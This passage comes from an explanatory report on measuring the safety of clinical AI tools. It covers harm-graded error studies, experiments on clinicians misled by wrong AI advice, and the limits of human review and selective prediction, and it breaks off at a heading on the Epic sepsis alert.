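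The other objection concerns the numbers. Dan O'Leary wrote in the forum thread on P1 and P2 that the split is "pedagogical and not practical" and pointed out that Annex C imposes no requirements. OpenRegulatory's template shows how rough the estimates can be. It gives a 1 per cent probability that a wrong Covid prediction leaves an infected user believing he is healthy, and suggests that the prevalence of Covid might serve as the estimate. Quantitative risk assessments are rarely accurate even for purely technical systems, according to research that Jia and colleagues cite in the medication study. Distribution shift adds to the uncertainty for learned models.

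One response is to rely less on probability. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* advises analysts to focus on finding software faults that could create hazardous situations, and says they will usually have to judge the risk by severity alone. Another response is to replace exact figures with categories such as "low" and "high", which ISO's technical guidance allows, according to *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models*. Some analysts assume that the software will fail. In a comment on the Johner Institute's blog, a member of a standards committee warns that this assumption is meant only for assigning software to a safety class, not for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

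Severity alone is enough to justify a control for missed sepsis, but it doesn't reflect a doubling in injuries caused by growing reliance on the alert, because each injury is as severe as before. Categories can hide the same change if 0.003 and 0.006 both count as "low". BSI's advice also suits conventional software better than learned models, because the probability of an undiscovered bug is hard to estimate, whereas a hospital can measure how often a model misses sepsis among its own patients.

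In the invented hospital, the share of missed cases that staff notice for themselves is the number most likely to be a guess. Observation on the wards can help to estimate it, as can experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice. Even a rough range is useful. If staff notice between 40 and 70 of every 100 missed cases, the hospital can expect between 3 and 6 serious injuries a year. It can then decide, before installing the alert, whether it would accept 6.

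## Tests on patient records in which each error is graded for harm

A hazard analysis lists errors that a tool might make. To learn which errors the tool does make, researchers can run it on real patient records or realistic cases and ask clinicians to look for mistakes. The clinicians then grade each mistake by how much harm would probably result if someone acted on it.

Many teams use a World Health Organization (WHO) scale with five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) defines severe harm as harm that requires life-saving or other major treatment and shortens life expectancy or causes major lasting damage. Simpler scales have two levels. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an oncologist separated errors that could influence a patient's care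 from errors that probably could not. The model had answered 95.3 per cent of questions about patients' records correctly, and an automated grader had selected the wrong answers for review. The oncologist would therefore not have seen any mistakes the grader missed.

A harm-graded test measures how often a tool errs and has an expert judge how much harm each error could cause. Unlike the calculation for the sepsis alert, it leaves out the share of errors that staff would catch.

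Few researchers run such tests. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Only 1,048 of them (23 per cent) used real patient data, and just 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. The rest used simulated scenarios or exam-style tasks. Even studies that use real data often lack any assessment of harm. Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024. Of these, 28 used real patient data, but only six analysed the models' failures and only one the risks to patients.

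### Medication reviews of 277 NHS patients

The study that produced the ramipril and Monomil XL errors is among the most detailed tests of this kind. Normand and colleagues selected 300 patients from the coded records of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, then excluded 23 because of poor data. A third of the original 300 had triggered a prescribing safety indicator, a rule that detects risky treatment such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma. Another third were similarly complex but had triggered no indicator, and the rest came from the wider population of patients who had triggered none.

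The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. It read each record, listed the problems with the patient's medicines and proposed what to do. An experienced clinician then checked its work.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the model flag patients who had a problem? | 206 of 206 (sensitivity 100%) |
| Did it leave patients without a problem unflagged? | 59 of 71 (specificity 83.1%) |
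| Among patients with a problem, did it get every issue right? | 121 of 206 |
| Among those 121, did it propose the right action? | 71 of 121 |
| Was the whole output correct? | 130 of 277 (46.9%) |

This system usually detected that something was wrong without identifying exactly what was wrong and what to do about it. Sensitivity and specificity alone would not show this, and would make the system look nearly ready for use.

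Normand and colleagues identified 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five types. The most common type, with 51 failures, was overconfidence in uncertain situations. In one case, the model detected that a patient was taking methotrexate with an interacting painkiller and recommended withholding the methotrexate. It did not suggest consulting the specialist first, although the patient's disease could have flared up without the drug.

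In 49 cases, the model applied a guideline without adapting it to the patient. In one, an 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and documented frailty had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and beta-blockers nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all of them. That might have suited a younger patient, but treatment for very frail people often prioritizes relieving symptoms over following guidelines.

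Another 30 failures, including the ramipril error, involved misunderstandings of how healthcare works in the UK. In 23 more, the model chose a reasonable goal but an unsafe way of reaching it. For example, it advised a severely obese woman to stop her contraceptive pill and only then discuss an alternative, which would have left her without contraception in the meantime. The remaining 25 failures were factual errors, such as the false statements about Monomil XL. In total, 153 failures concerned reasoning about context, about six times the number of factual errors.

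A clinician graded the failures on the WHO scale, assuming that each recommendation was carried out without further review. The grades were no harm for 48.3 per cent, mild harm for 43.5 per cent and moderate harm for 7.5 per cent. These percentages fit 147 gradings, not 178, so the clinician may have given roughly one grade per affected patient. The clinician graded only one failure as severe and none as death. The severe case involved a 76-year-old woman with heart failure who was taking verapamil. The model correctly recognised that verapamil is unsafe in heart failure and recommended stopping it immediately, but the drug was controlling her heart rate.

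The low grades are encouraging, although Normand and colleagues caution that changes to long-term medicines may offer fewer opportunities for disaster than emergency care does. The headline accuracy is less secure. One clinician reviewed all the patients while looking at the model's output, which could have encouraged agreement. To estimate this effect, the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. When it had flagged a patient at first, it did so again 96.4 per cent of the time. When it had not, it left the patient unflagged only 62.9 per cent of the time. From these rates they calculated how often the model should agree with a fixed set of correct answers:

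(206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) ÷ 277 = 0.878

The clinician actually agreed with the model for 95.7 per cent of patients, 7.9 points more. The researchers attribute the gap to the model's output influencing the clinician. Some of it could come from how they chose patients, because 44 of the 59 patients the model correctly left unflagged came from a group sampled partly on that basis. The perfect sensitivity deserves particular caution because it depends on a clinician finding no problem in any of the 59 patients for whom the screen showed none.

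The test also used a model that is now more than a year old. The researchers tried other open-weight models, including one with extra medical training, but these did worse on an automated score. They did not test the strongest proprietary models of the time, so the study can't show how often a current leading model would make the same mistakes.

### Failures of context

These results show that technical and domain-specific risk can be hard to separate. The advice to restart four heart drugs is wrong because of the woman's frailty and the likely aims of her care. A test that included only her heart conditions would probably have marked the advice correct.

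The model's instructions already included a sentence about split doses, which applied to the ramipril error, and another about considering whether a patient was receiving end-of-life care. The model still made both kinds of mistake, which is evidence of a weakness in the model itself rather than a gap in its instructions.

Other failures may owe more to how the researchers set up the system, which a clinic could change without changing the model. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions, which required specific action and ruled out vague recommendations, may have contributed to overconfidence. The model could not request more information or look up a guideline. It also was not given free-text notes, where a doctor might have recorded why a patient stopped a drug.

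The six-to-one ratio depends partly on how the researchers classified the failures. They counted nine failures to recognise a safety concern, such as a missing folic acid prescription, as overconfidence, but these could also be gaps in knowledge. Reclassifying them that way would reduce the ratio to about four to one, with errors of context still predominant. The researchers also counted 11 uses of thresholds that contradict UK guidelines as factual errors. Treating those as misunderstandings of local practice would raise the ratio to about twelve to one.

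### Missed abnormalities in colon biopsies

The setting can also make an error harmless. *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines IGUANA, software that sorts images of bowel tissue into normal and abnormal. Its developers want it to report normal slides without a pathologist looking at them. A pathologist will correct the error if IGUANA wrongly calls a slide abnormal, but nobody will check a slide it wrongly calls normal.

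IGUANA missed an abnormality on 220 of 5,054 slides, or 4.4 per cent. It missed an abnormality on at least one slide for 164 of 2,080 patients, or 7.9 per cent. The rate per patient is higher because patients often have several slides, and an error can occur on any of them.

For 129 of the affected patients, the software had assessed every colon specimen from the examination, so doctors could judge the effect on the patient's overall care. They used a scale that the Royal College of Pathologists had applied to human errors.

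| Harm if the error had occurred in practice | Patients | Share of 129 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 88.4% |
| Minimal, such as a delay of under three months | 10 | 7.8% |
| Minor | 3 | 2.3% |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.8% |
| Major | 1 | 0.8% |

The most common reason a miss was harmless was that other biopsies from the same patient showed the abnormality. Almost as often, the missed finding was a low-risk polyp that the doctor had already removed. Some patients were already receiving the right treatment, and in others the finding was too slight to matter.

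Evans and colleagues also graded each slide as if it were the patient's only one. On that assumption, 57.1 per cent of the misses would have caused some harm. The errors were the same in both analyses, but the second left out the protection that a patient's other biopsies give. A clinic that takes fewer biopsies per patient could therefore see more harm from the same software.

If the 129 patients are typical of everyone with a missed slide, about 9 in every 1,000 patients examined would suffer some harm, usually a short delay. The estimate for major harm is much less certain because it is based on one patient. The most serious diagnosis that IGUANA missed was a cancer with an unusual appearance, and the sample is too small to estimate how often it would miss such cancers.

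### Weighting errors by harm

An ordinary error rate gives a missed cancer the same weight as a missed harmless polyp. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, graded errors by their potential harm when they tested a note-writing system on 25 mock primary-care consultations. They tried 18 versions of the system and recruited 50 doctors to check the notes. They classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

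The system invented content in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47 per cent), and 84 of these inventions were major. It omitted 1,712 of 49,590 sentences from the consultations (3.45 per cent), and 286 of these omissions were major. Inventions were more likely than omissions to be major (44 per cent against 17 per cent), but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three times as many major errors.

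Asgari and colleagues then rated the risk of the major errors, using a method inspired by medical device certification. Such methods commonly use a risk matrix, a grid that combines the likelihood of an error with the severity of its consequences. A rare error can therefore rank above a common one if it could do much more harm.

The same idea can produce a single score. In this example, which uses invented numbers and weights, two models each write 1,000 notes with at most one error per note.

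| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes without an error | 980 | 960 |
| Minor errors, such as a wrong date for an old cold | 10 | 38 |
| Major errors, such as a missing penicillin allergy | 10 | 2 |
| Score if a minor error counts 1 and a major error 10 | 110 | 58 |

Model A is more accurate, but it makes five times as many major errors and has almost twice the harm score. Which model scores worse depends on the weights. If a major error counts *w* times as much as a minor one, the scores are 10 + 10*w* for Model A and 38 + 2*w* for Model B. Model A is worse whenever *w* is greater than 3.5, so Model B is the better choice for a hospital that considers a missing allergy more than 3.5 times as bad as a wrong date.

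Grading also helped Asgari and colleagues improve their system. Across the 25 consultations, a change to the instructions reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 and major inventions from 4 to 1. Another version, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, raised major omissions from 24 to 47 and major inventions from 4 to 25.

### When accuracy and danger come apart

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, looked for such differences across 34 LLMs. They used 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions, which are further from practice than patient records. A radiologist labelled every answer option in advance. A wrong answer counted as a high-risk error if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement.

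Each model answered the questions under six conditions that differed in the information supplied to it. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong answers that were high-risk, calculated from the published averages.

| Information supplied with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| A radiologist's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |
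| The same explanation with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| Results of a single search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| A report from a multi-step search of the same site | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| As much retrieved text as the model could accept | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% |

The multi-step search made the models more accurate than the single search did, but high-risk errors rose from 9.6 to 10.3 per cent. Dangerous errors that a model consistently repeated when asked the same question several times rose from 5.7 to 8.0 per cent.

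The difference in high-risk errors is small, less than two questions in 200. The labels are also uncertain, since a second radiologist agreed with the first on whether an option was high-risk only 59.8 per cent of the time. Large gains in accuracy also brought large gains in safety, as the radiologist's explanations show. The study is good evidence that a small improvement in accuracy does not guarantee fewer dangerous errors, but it does not show that accuracy and safety are unrelated.

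Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on the conditions of deployment than on the model. Deployment conditions accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in high-risk errors, and model family for 8 per cent. However, in two of the six conditions the models received an explanation from someone who knew the right answer, which no hospital can supply. Those two conditions probably account for much of their effect.

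Checking one model's answers against another's offered limited protection. When given no supporting information, all three models in a panel chose the same wrong answer to an average of 5.9 per cent of questions. On one question, 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error.

### Newer models on realistic cases

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, tested six models between August and December 2025 on 54 difficult emergency cases from a Beijing hospital. They put each case to each model three times. Two emergency physicians scored the diagnosis, next steps and treatment from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as dangerous if any score was 2 or less. By this standard, 44 of 972 answers (4.5 per cent) were dangerous.

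The two models with the highest average scores, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1, also gave the fewest dangerous answers. Among the lower-scoring models, a higher average did not reliably mean fewer dangerous answers. GPT-5.1 scored clearly better than DeepSeek V3.1, at 12.9 against 11.5 out of 15, but gave 12 dangerous answers while DeepSeek V3.1 gave 11. These counts are too small to establish which of the two is safer.

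GPT-5.1's 12 dangerous answers came from 12 different cases, and it gave no dangerous answer on the other two attempts at each case, while DeepSeek V3.1's 11 came from only five cases. A hospital that tested GPT-5.1 once on each case would have seen about four dangerous answers and could have wrongly concluded that the other 50 cases were safe.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a larger test and have since applied it to models from 2026. They created 100 cases from real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, changing details to protect patients. They listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases, and three physicians rated each action from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm). Ratings from 4 to 6 carry no penalty. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agree.

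Across 20 LLMs and four clinical AI tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 per cent. Omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. The four clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, did best. Searching helped only modestly in the radiology test, and the difference may be that the clinical tools find better evidence.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that a doctor doing nothing would carry potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, more than any of the models did. Withholding advice therefore has risks, but doing nothing is an easy standard to beat, since a real doctor without AI would do something. The scoring is also strict in that the automated grader often recorded an omission when a model implied an action without stating it, though a doctor might well have filled in the gap.

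Automated grading makes tests of this size practical, but its reliability depends on the task. In the test by Wu and colleagues, physicians had already judged the harm of every action, and the grader only had to match a model's advice to those actions. The grader's agreement with physicians was 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, about the same as physicians' agreement with each other (0.78). Asking models to judge quality directly is less reliable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of models to grade harm, cites research in which the scores of different LLM judges barely agreed (0.04 on a similar scale).

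### If nobody intervenes

All these grades describe the harm that would follow if nobody intervened, so they overstate the danger wherever clinicians recognise bad advice. Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice can measure how often they recognise it. The grades suit IGUANA better than the medication reviewer, because in IGUANA's intended use no pathologist would be there to catch a missed abnormality.

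Grading errors one at a time can also understate harm, because it leaves out the work that a tool creates. Wu and colleagues told their physicians to consider only medical harm to the patient, not costs or effects on the health system. Those effects could matter. In the NHS medication study, the model flagged for intervention 46.3 per cent of the patients who had triggered no safety indicator, and about one in ten of those flags was wrong. In a practice with 10,000 such patients, it would flag 4,630, including roughly 450 who needed no change. According to Normand and colleagues, the NHS already lacks the capacity to meet its targets for medication reviews. A needless review might be graded "no harm" for the patient who receives it, even if it takes up an appointment that someone with a dangerous prescription needed.

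## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

Grading an error by the harm it would do if nobody intervened does not show how often somebody would intervene. Researchers can measure this by giving clinicians a set of cases and controlling the advice that comes with each. In the fullest version of this experiment, clinicians judge some cases without advice, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how many of a model's errors end up in the clinicians' decisions.

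Some research teams insert wrong advice deliberately, so they can include as many errors as they need. Others show clinicians the unedited output of a real model and rely on the model's mistakes, which are more realistic but less frequent.

### A biased model with explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged two cases without a model, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of what had influenced the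 predictions.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are from a baseline accuracy of 73.0 per cent. Without explanations, the biased model lowered accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. On these figures, clinicians would be more accurate with no advice if more than about one in five predictions came from the biased model.

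The explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from the wrong advice, even though they showed the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so explanations could have made matters slightly worse or recovered more than half of the loss.

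### How much experience helps

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

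When the suggestion was correct, experience made almost no difference. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3 per cent. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8 per cent correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8 per cent and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent. The radiologists had suggestions for every mammogram, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly without them.

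Wrong advice may also make people look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI missed the cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent, and they spent less time looking at those images. The drop in sensitivity is about as large as the one assumed for staff who came to rely on the hypothetical sepsis alert.

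False alarms affect inexperienced radiologists most. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial detection software and once without. The software had raised a false alarm on half of the scans in ordinary use. When the three inexperienced radiologists read those scans without the software, they were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm at the flagged location, but with the software they were certain in only 7 of 30. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the software and 9 times without it. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

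The inexperienced readers also gained most from the software. Their sensitivity rose from 69 to 100 per cent, while their specificity fell from 81 to 66 per cent, though the fall was not statistically significant. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common aneurysms are, and about 2 per cent of people have one. Suppose that software detects 95 per cent of aneurysms and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, it would find 19 aneurysms and raise 98 false alarms. If inexperienced readers reacted to the false alarms as they did in the experiment, they would order about 39 extra MRI scans, and other patients would have to wait for the scanner.

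### Clinicians using language models

Training physicians to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

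Reasoning scores averaged 84.9 per cent among physicians offered sound advice on all six cases and 73.3 per cent among those offered flawed advice on three of them, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where the advice was sound for everyone, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

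Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a model's own mistakes as the wrong advice in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answers and sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. CORA led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers, but they also abandoned 23 right ones.

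Physicians accepted CORA's advice more often when they thought a source supported it, whether the advice was right or wrong. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 93 of 121 cases with apparent support and 17 of 50 without. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases with apparent support, compared with 23 of 25 without. The last two groups are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random, so persuasive sources may have appeared more often with harder questions. Still, a plausible source seems to make a wrong answer much harder to resist.

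Experiments have had mixed results on whether written explanations help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

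| GPT-4's output | How often radiologists gave the same diagnosis when its first choice was wrong |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25.0–30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 63.3–80.0% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the model's reasoning as when they saw almost no explanation, so the table does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Some of the gain from the reasoning probably came from the model's higher accuracy, which was 80 per cent when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it gave a single diagnosis. The reasoning still had an advantage after adjustment for the model's correctness, so it may have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses. The poor result for the ranked list is surprising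 because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early.

Pooling studies has not settled whether LLMs help clinicians. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies published up to June 2025, but only two measured diagnostic or interpretive accuracy in a comparable way. They estimated that clinicians with an LLM were 1.59 times as accurate as clinicians alone, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which makes the estimate almost uninformative. Scores that combined diagnosis and management improved by 4.88 points, but the predicted result for a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. LLMs improved the quality of documentation, but factual error rates remained at about 26 to 36 per cent.

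### The arithmetic of clinician and model

The accuracy of a clinician working with a model depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *a* the chance that the clinician accepts a wrong output, and *r* the chance that the clinician rejects a right one. In a yes-or-no decision:

accuracy of the pair = (1 − *e*) × (1 − *r*) + *e* × (1 − *a*)

Here (1 − *e*) × (1 − *r*) is the share of cases in which the model is right and the clinician agrees, and *e* × (1 − *a*) is the share in which the model is wrong and the clinician corrects it. With more than two options, a clinician can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so the table counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice towards *a*, and every wrong final answer after right advice towards *r*. The figures are calculated from the published results.

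| Clinicians | *e* | *a* | *r* | Accuracy of the advice alone | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians using CORA | 12.5% | 66.3% | 10.4% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Inexperienced mammogram readers | 30.0% | 80.2% | 20.3% | 70.0% | 61.7% |
| Very experienced mammogram readers | 30.0% | 54.5% | 17.7% | 70.0% | 71.3% |

Physicians did better with CORA than alone, but not as well as CORA by itself. They reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong, and a wrong one in 67 of the 644 in which it was right. In 61 of those 67, they had started with a wrong answer and did not correct it. Rejecting good advice therefore accounted for many of their errors, although automation bias gets more attention. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier randomised trial, found that access to an LLM did not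 significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the LLM scored higher on its own.

A reviewer improves on the model's accuracy only if they correct more wrong answers than they introduce. With the values of *a* and *r* from the CORA experiment, that happens when the model is wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time. On open-ended questions from recent case reports, CORA with a similar model was wrong 38 per cent of the time. If physicians behaved the same way on those questions, physicians working with CORA would be right in about 68 per cent of cases, compared with 62 per cent for CORA alone.

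This does not justify removing doctors whenever a model is accurate. The dermatology questions came from public benchmarks that could have been in the model's training data, and physicians could not examine a patient or ask follow-up questions. The formula also treats all errors as equal. A reviewer who introduces several harmless errors but stops one fatal dose may make care safer but less accurate.

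### Does a human in the loop control the risk?

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). For a hazard analysis, the useful measure of this review is the share of wrong outputs that still end in a right decision (1 − *a*). That share was 20 per cent for inexperienced mammogram readers, 34 per cent for physicians using CORA and 46 per cent for very experienced mammogram readers. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4 rejected it about 70 per cent of the time when it was wrong, though they did not necessarily replace it with the right one. Human review therefore reduces risk, but there is little support for a safety case that assumes it will stop nearly every error.

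The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II says current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) call human review more symbolic than protective, partly because clinicians' working conditions prevent them from questioning outputs properly. They add that one reviewer cannot see harms that fall unevenly across groups of patients. A doctor may find each of 50 decisions reasonable without noticing that the tool under-treats older women. But "symbolic" is too strong, since reviewers in the experiments corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors.

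Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who propose four conditions for effective review:

- **Knowledge.** Clinicians understand the system well enough to judge its output. Physicians who took a plausible citation as proof of CORA's answer lacked a way to tell when it was wrong.
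- **Time and attention.** They have the time to assess the output and, in the wording of Sebin and Karaman Sebin, the "cognitive space". In the aneurysm experiment, the software cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds. A department that uses the saving to schedule more scans leaves no time for additional checks.
- **Authority.** They can challenge a recommendation. Two radiologists in the same experiment said that they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted them.
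- **A real chance to intervene.** They can still change what happens to the patient. A pathologist who never sees the slides that IGUANA reports as normal has no such chance.

These conditions seem necessary but may not be sufficient. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had AI training, an average of 12.5 minutes per case and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. Their general knowledge of how LLMs fail was not enough for them to identify which of the six recommendations to distrust.

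### Withholding doubtful advice

If clinicians cannot reliably recognise wrong advice, a system could hide its low-confidence predictions, an approach called selective prediction. Engineers usually test this in simulations, on the assumption that a clinician who receives no prediction will decide as if the AI did not exist.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians and a similar set of patients with respiratory failure. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the system hid wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. The table covers only conditions where the system had identified a potentially harmful prediction.

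| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given to patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment not given to patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Participants had to confirm that a deferral meant no prediction either way before they could continue, but some may have read it as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. They may also have focused on the diagnoses for which the model showed a score. The researchers note that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure, so a hospital should not assume that withholding advice is safe.

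With AI, the rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision support before and by 13 points among those who had not. This suggests training could help, but the comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older participants.

The experiment also tested selective prediction with an unusually good filter. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real system would have to estimate which predictions were wrong and would fail to hide some of them.

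Another approach is to show the advice with a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them with planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

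That is a useful gain, but tests with planted errors may overstate how well the method works. Other models may easily spot a mistake that a researcher has written into ChatGPT's answer, but they are less likely to spot one they would make themselves. In the radiology test by Wind and colleagues, all three models in a panel sometimes chose the same wrong answer, and in such a case the light could be green despite the error.

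### From written cases to patients

All of these experiments differ from practice in ways that affect their results. Wrong advice is far more common in them than it should be in a working tool. Half of the ChatGPT recommendations in the flawed sets were wrong, as were 30 per cent of the mammogram suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, advises against applying the mammography figures directly to practice because of this error rate and because the system was simulated.

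The formula allows a partial correction. If suggestions are wrong 30 per cent of the time, then for every 100 mammograms, very experienced radiologists would make about 16 wrong ratings after wrong advice. If the tool were wrong 5 per cent of the time and *a* stayed the same, they would make about 3. But *a* might change, because people who see a tool succeed day after day may check it less. An experiment with frequent errors can therefore overstate the total damage while understating how readily clinicians accept each error.

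Written cases also remove workload and consequences, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. Jabbour and colleagues told participants in the withholding experiment that nine cases would take about 20 minutes, and paid them with a gift card. Clinicians responsible for a real patient might be more careful, but they might also be tired and interrupted, and repeated alerts can wear down their attention in a way that six cases cannot. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of LLM support use fixed written cases or structured tasks, whereas in a consultation the doctor is still gathering information when advice arrives.

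The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead trained clinicians, but a hospital cannot take a value of *a* from them for its own hazard analysis. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that organisations test before launch how staff respond to incorrect advice, and track after launch how often staff follow it.

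## Observation of predictive tools in hospitals and clinics

Experiments with written cases leave out crowded wards, slow internet connections and long-term use. Researchers can study these conditions by watching a tool at work or by analysing the records of the patients it assessed. However, they cannot control what else affects patients, so if patients do worse after a hospital installs a tool, the cause may be the tool, a staff shortage or a bad winter for flu. The best-documented cases are a sepsis alert, a score that allocates extra care, an eye-screening system and a risk score for military veterans.

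### The Epic sepsis alert

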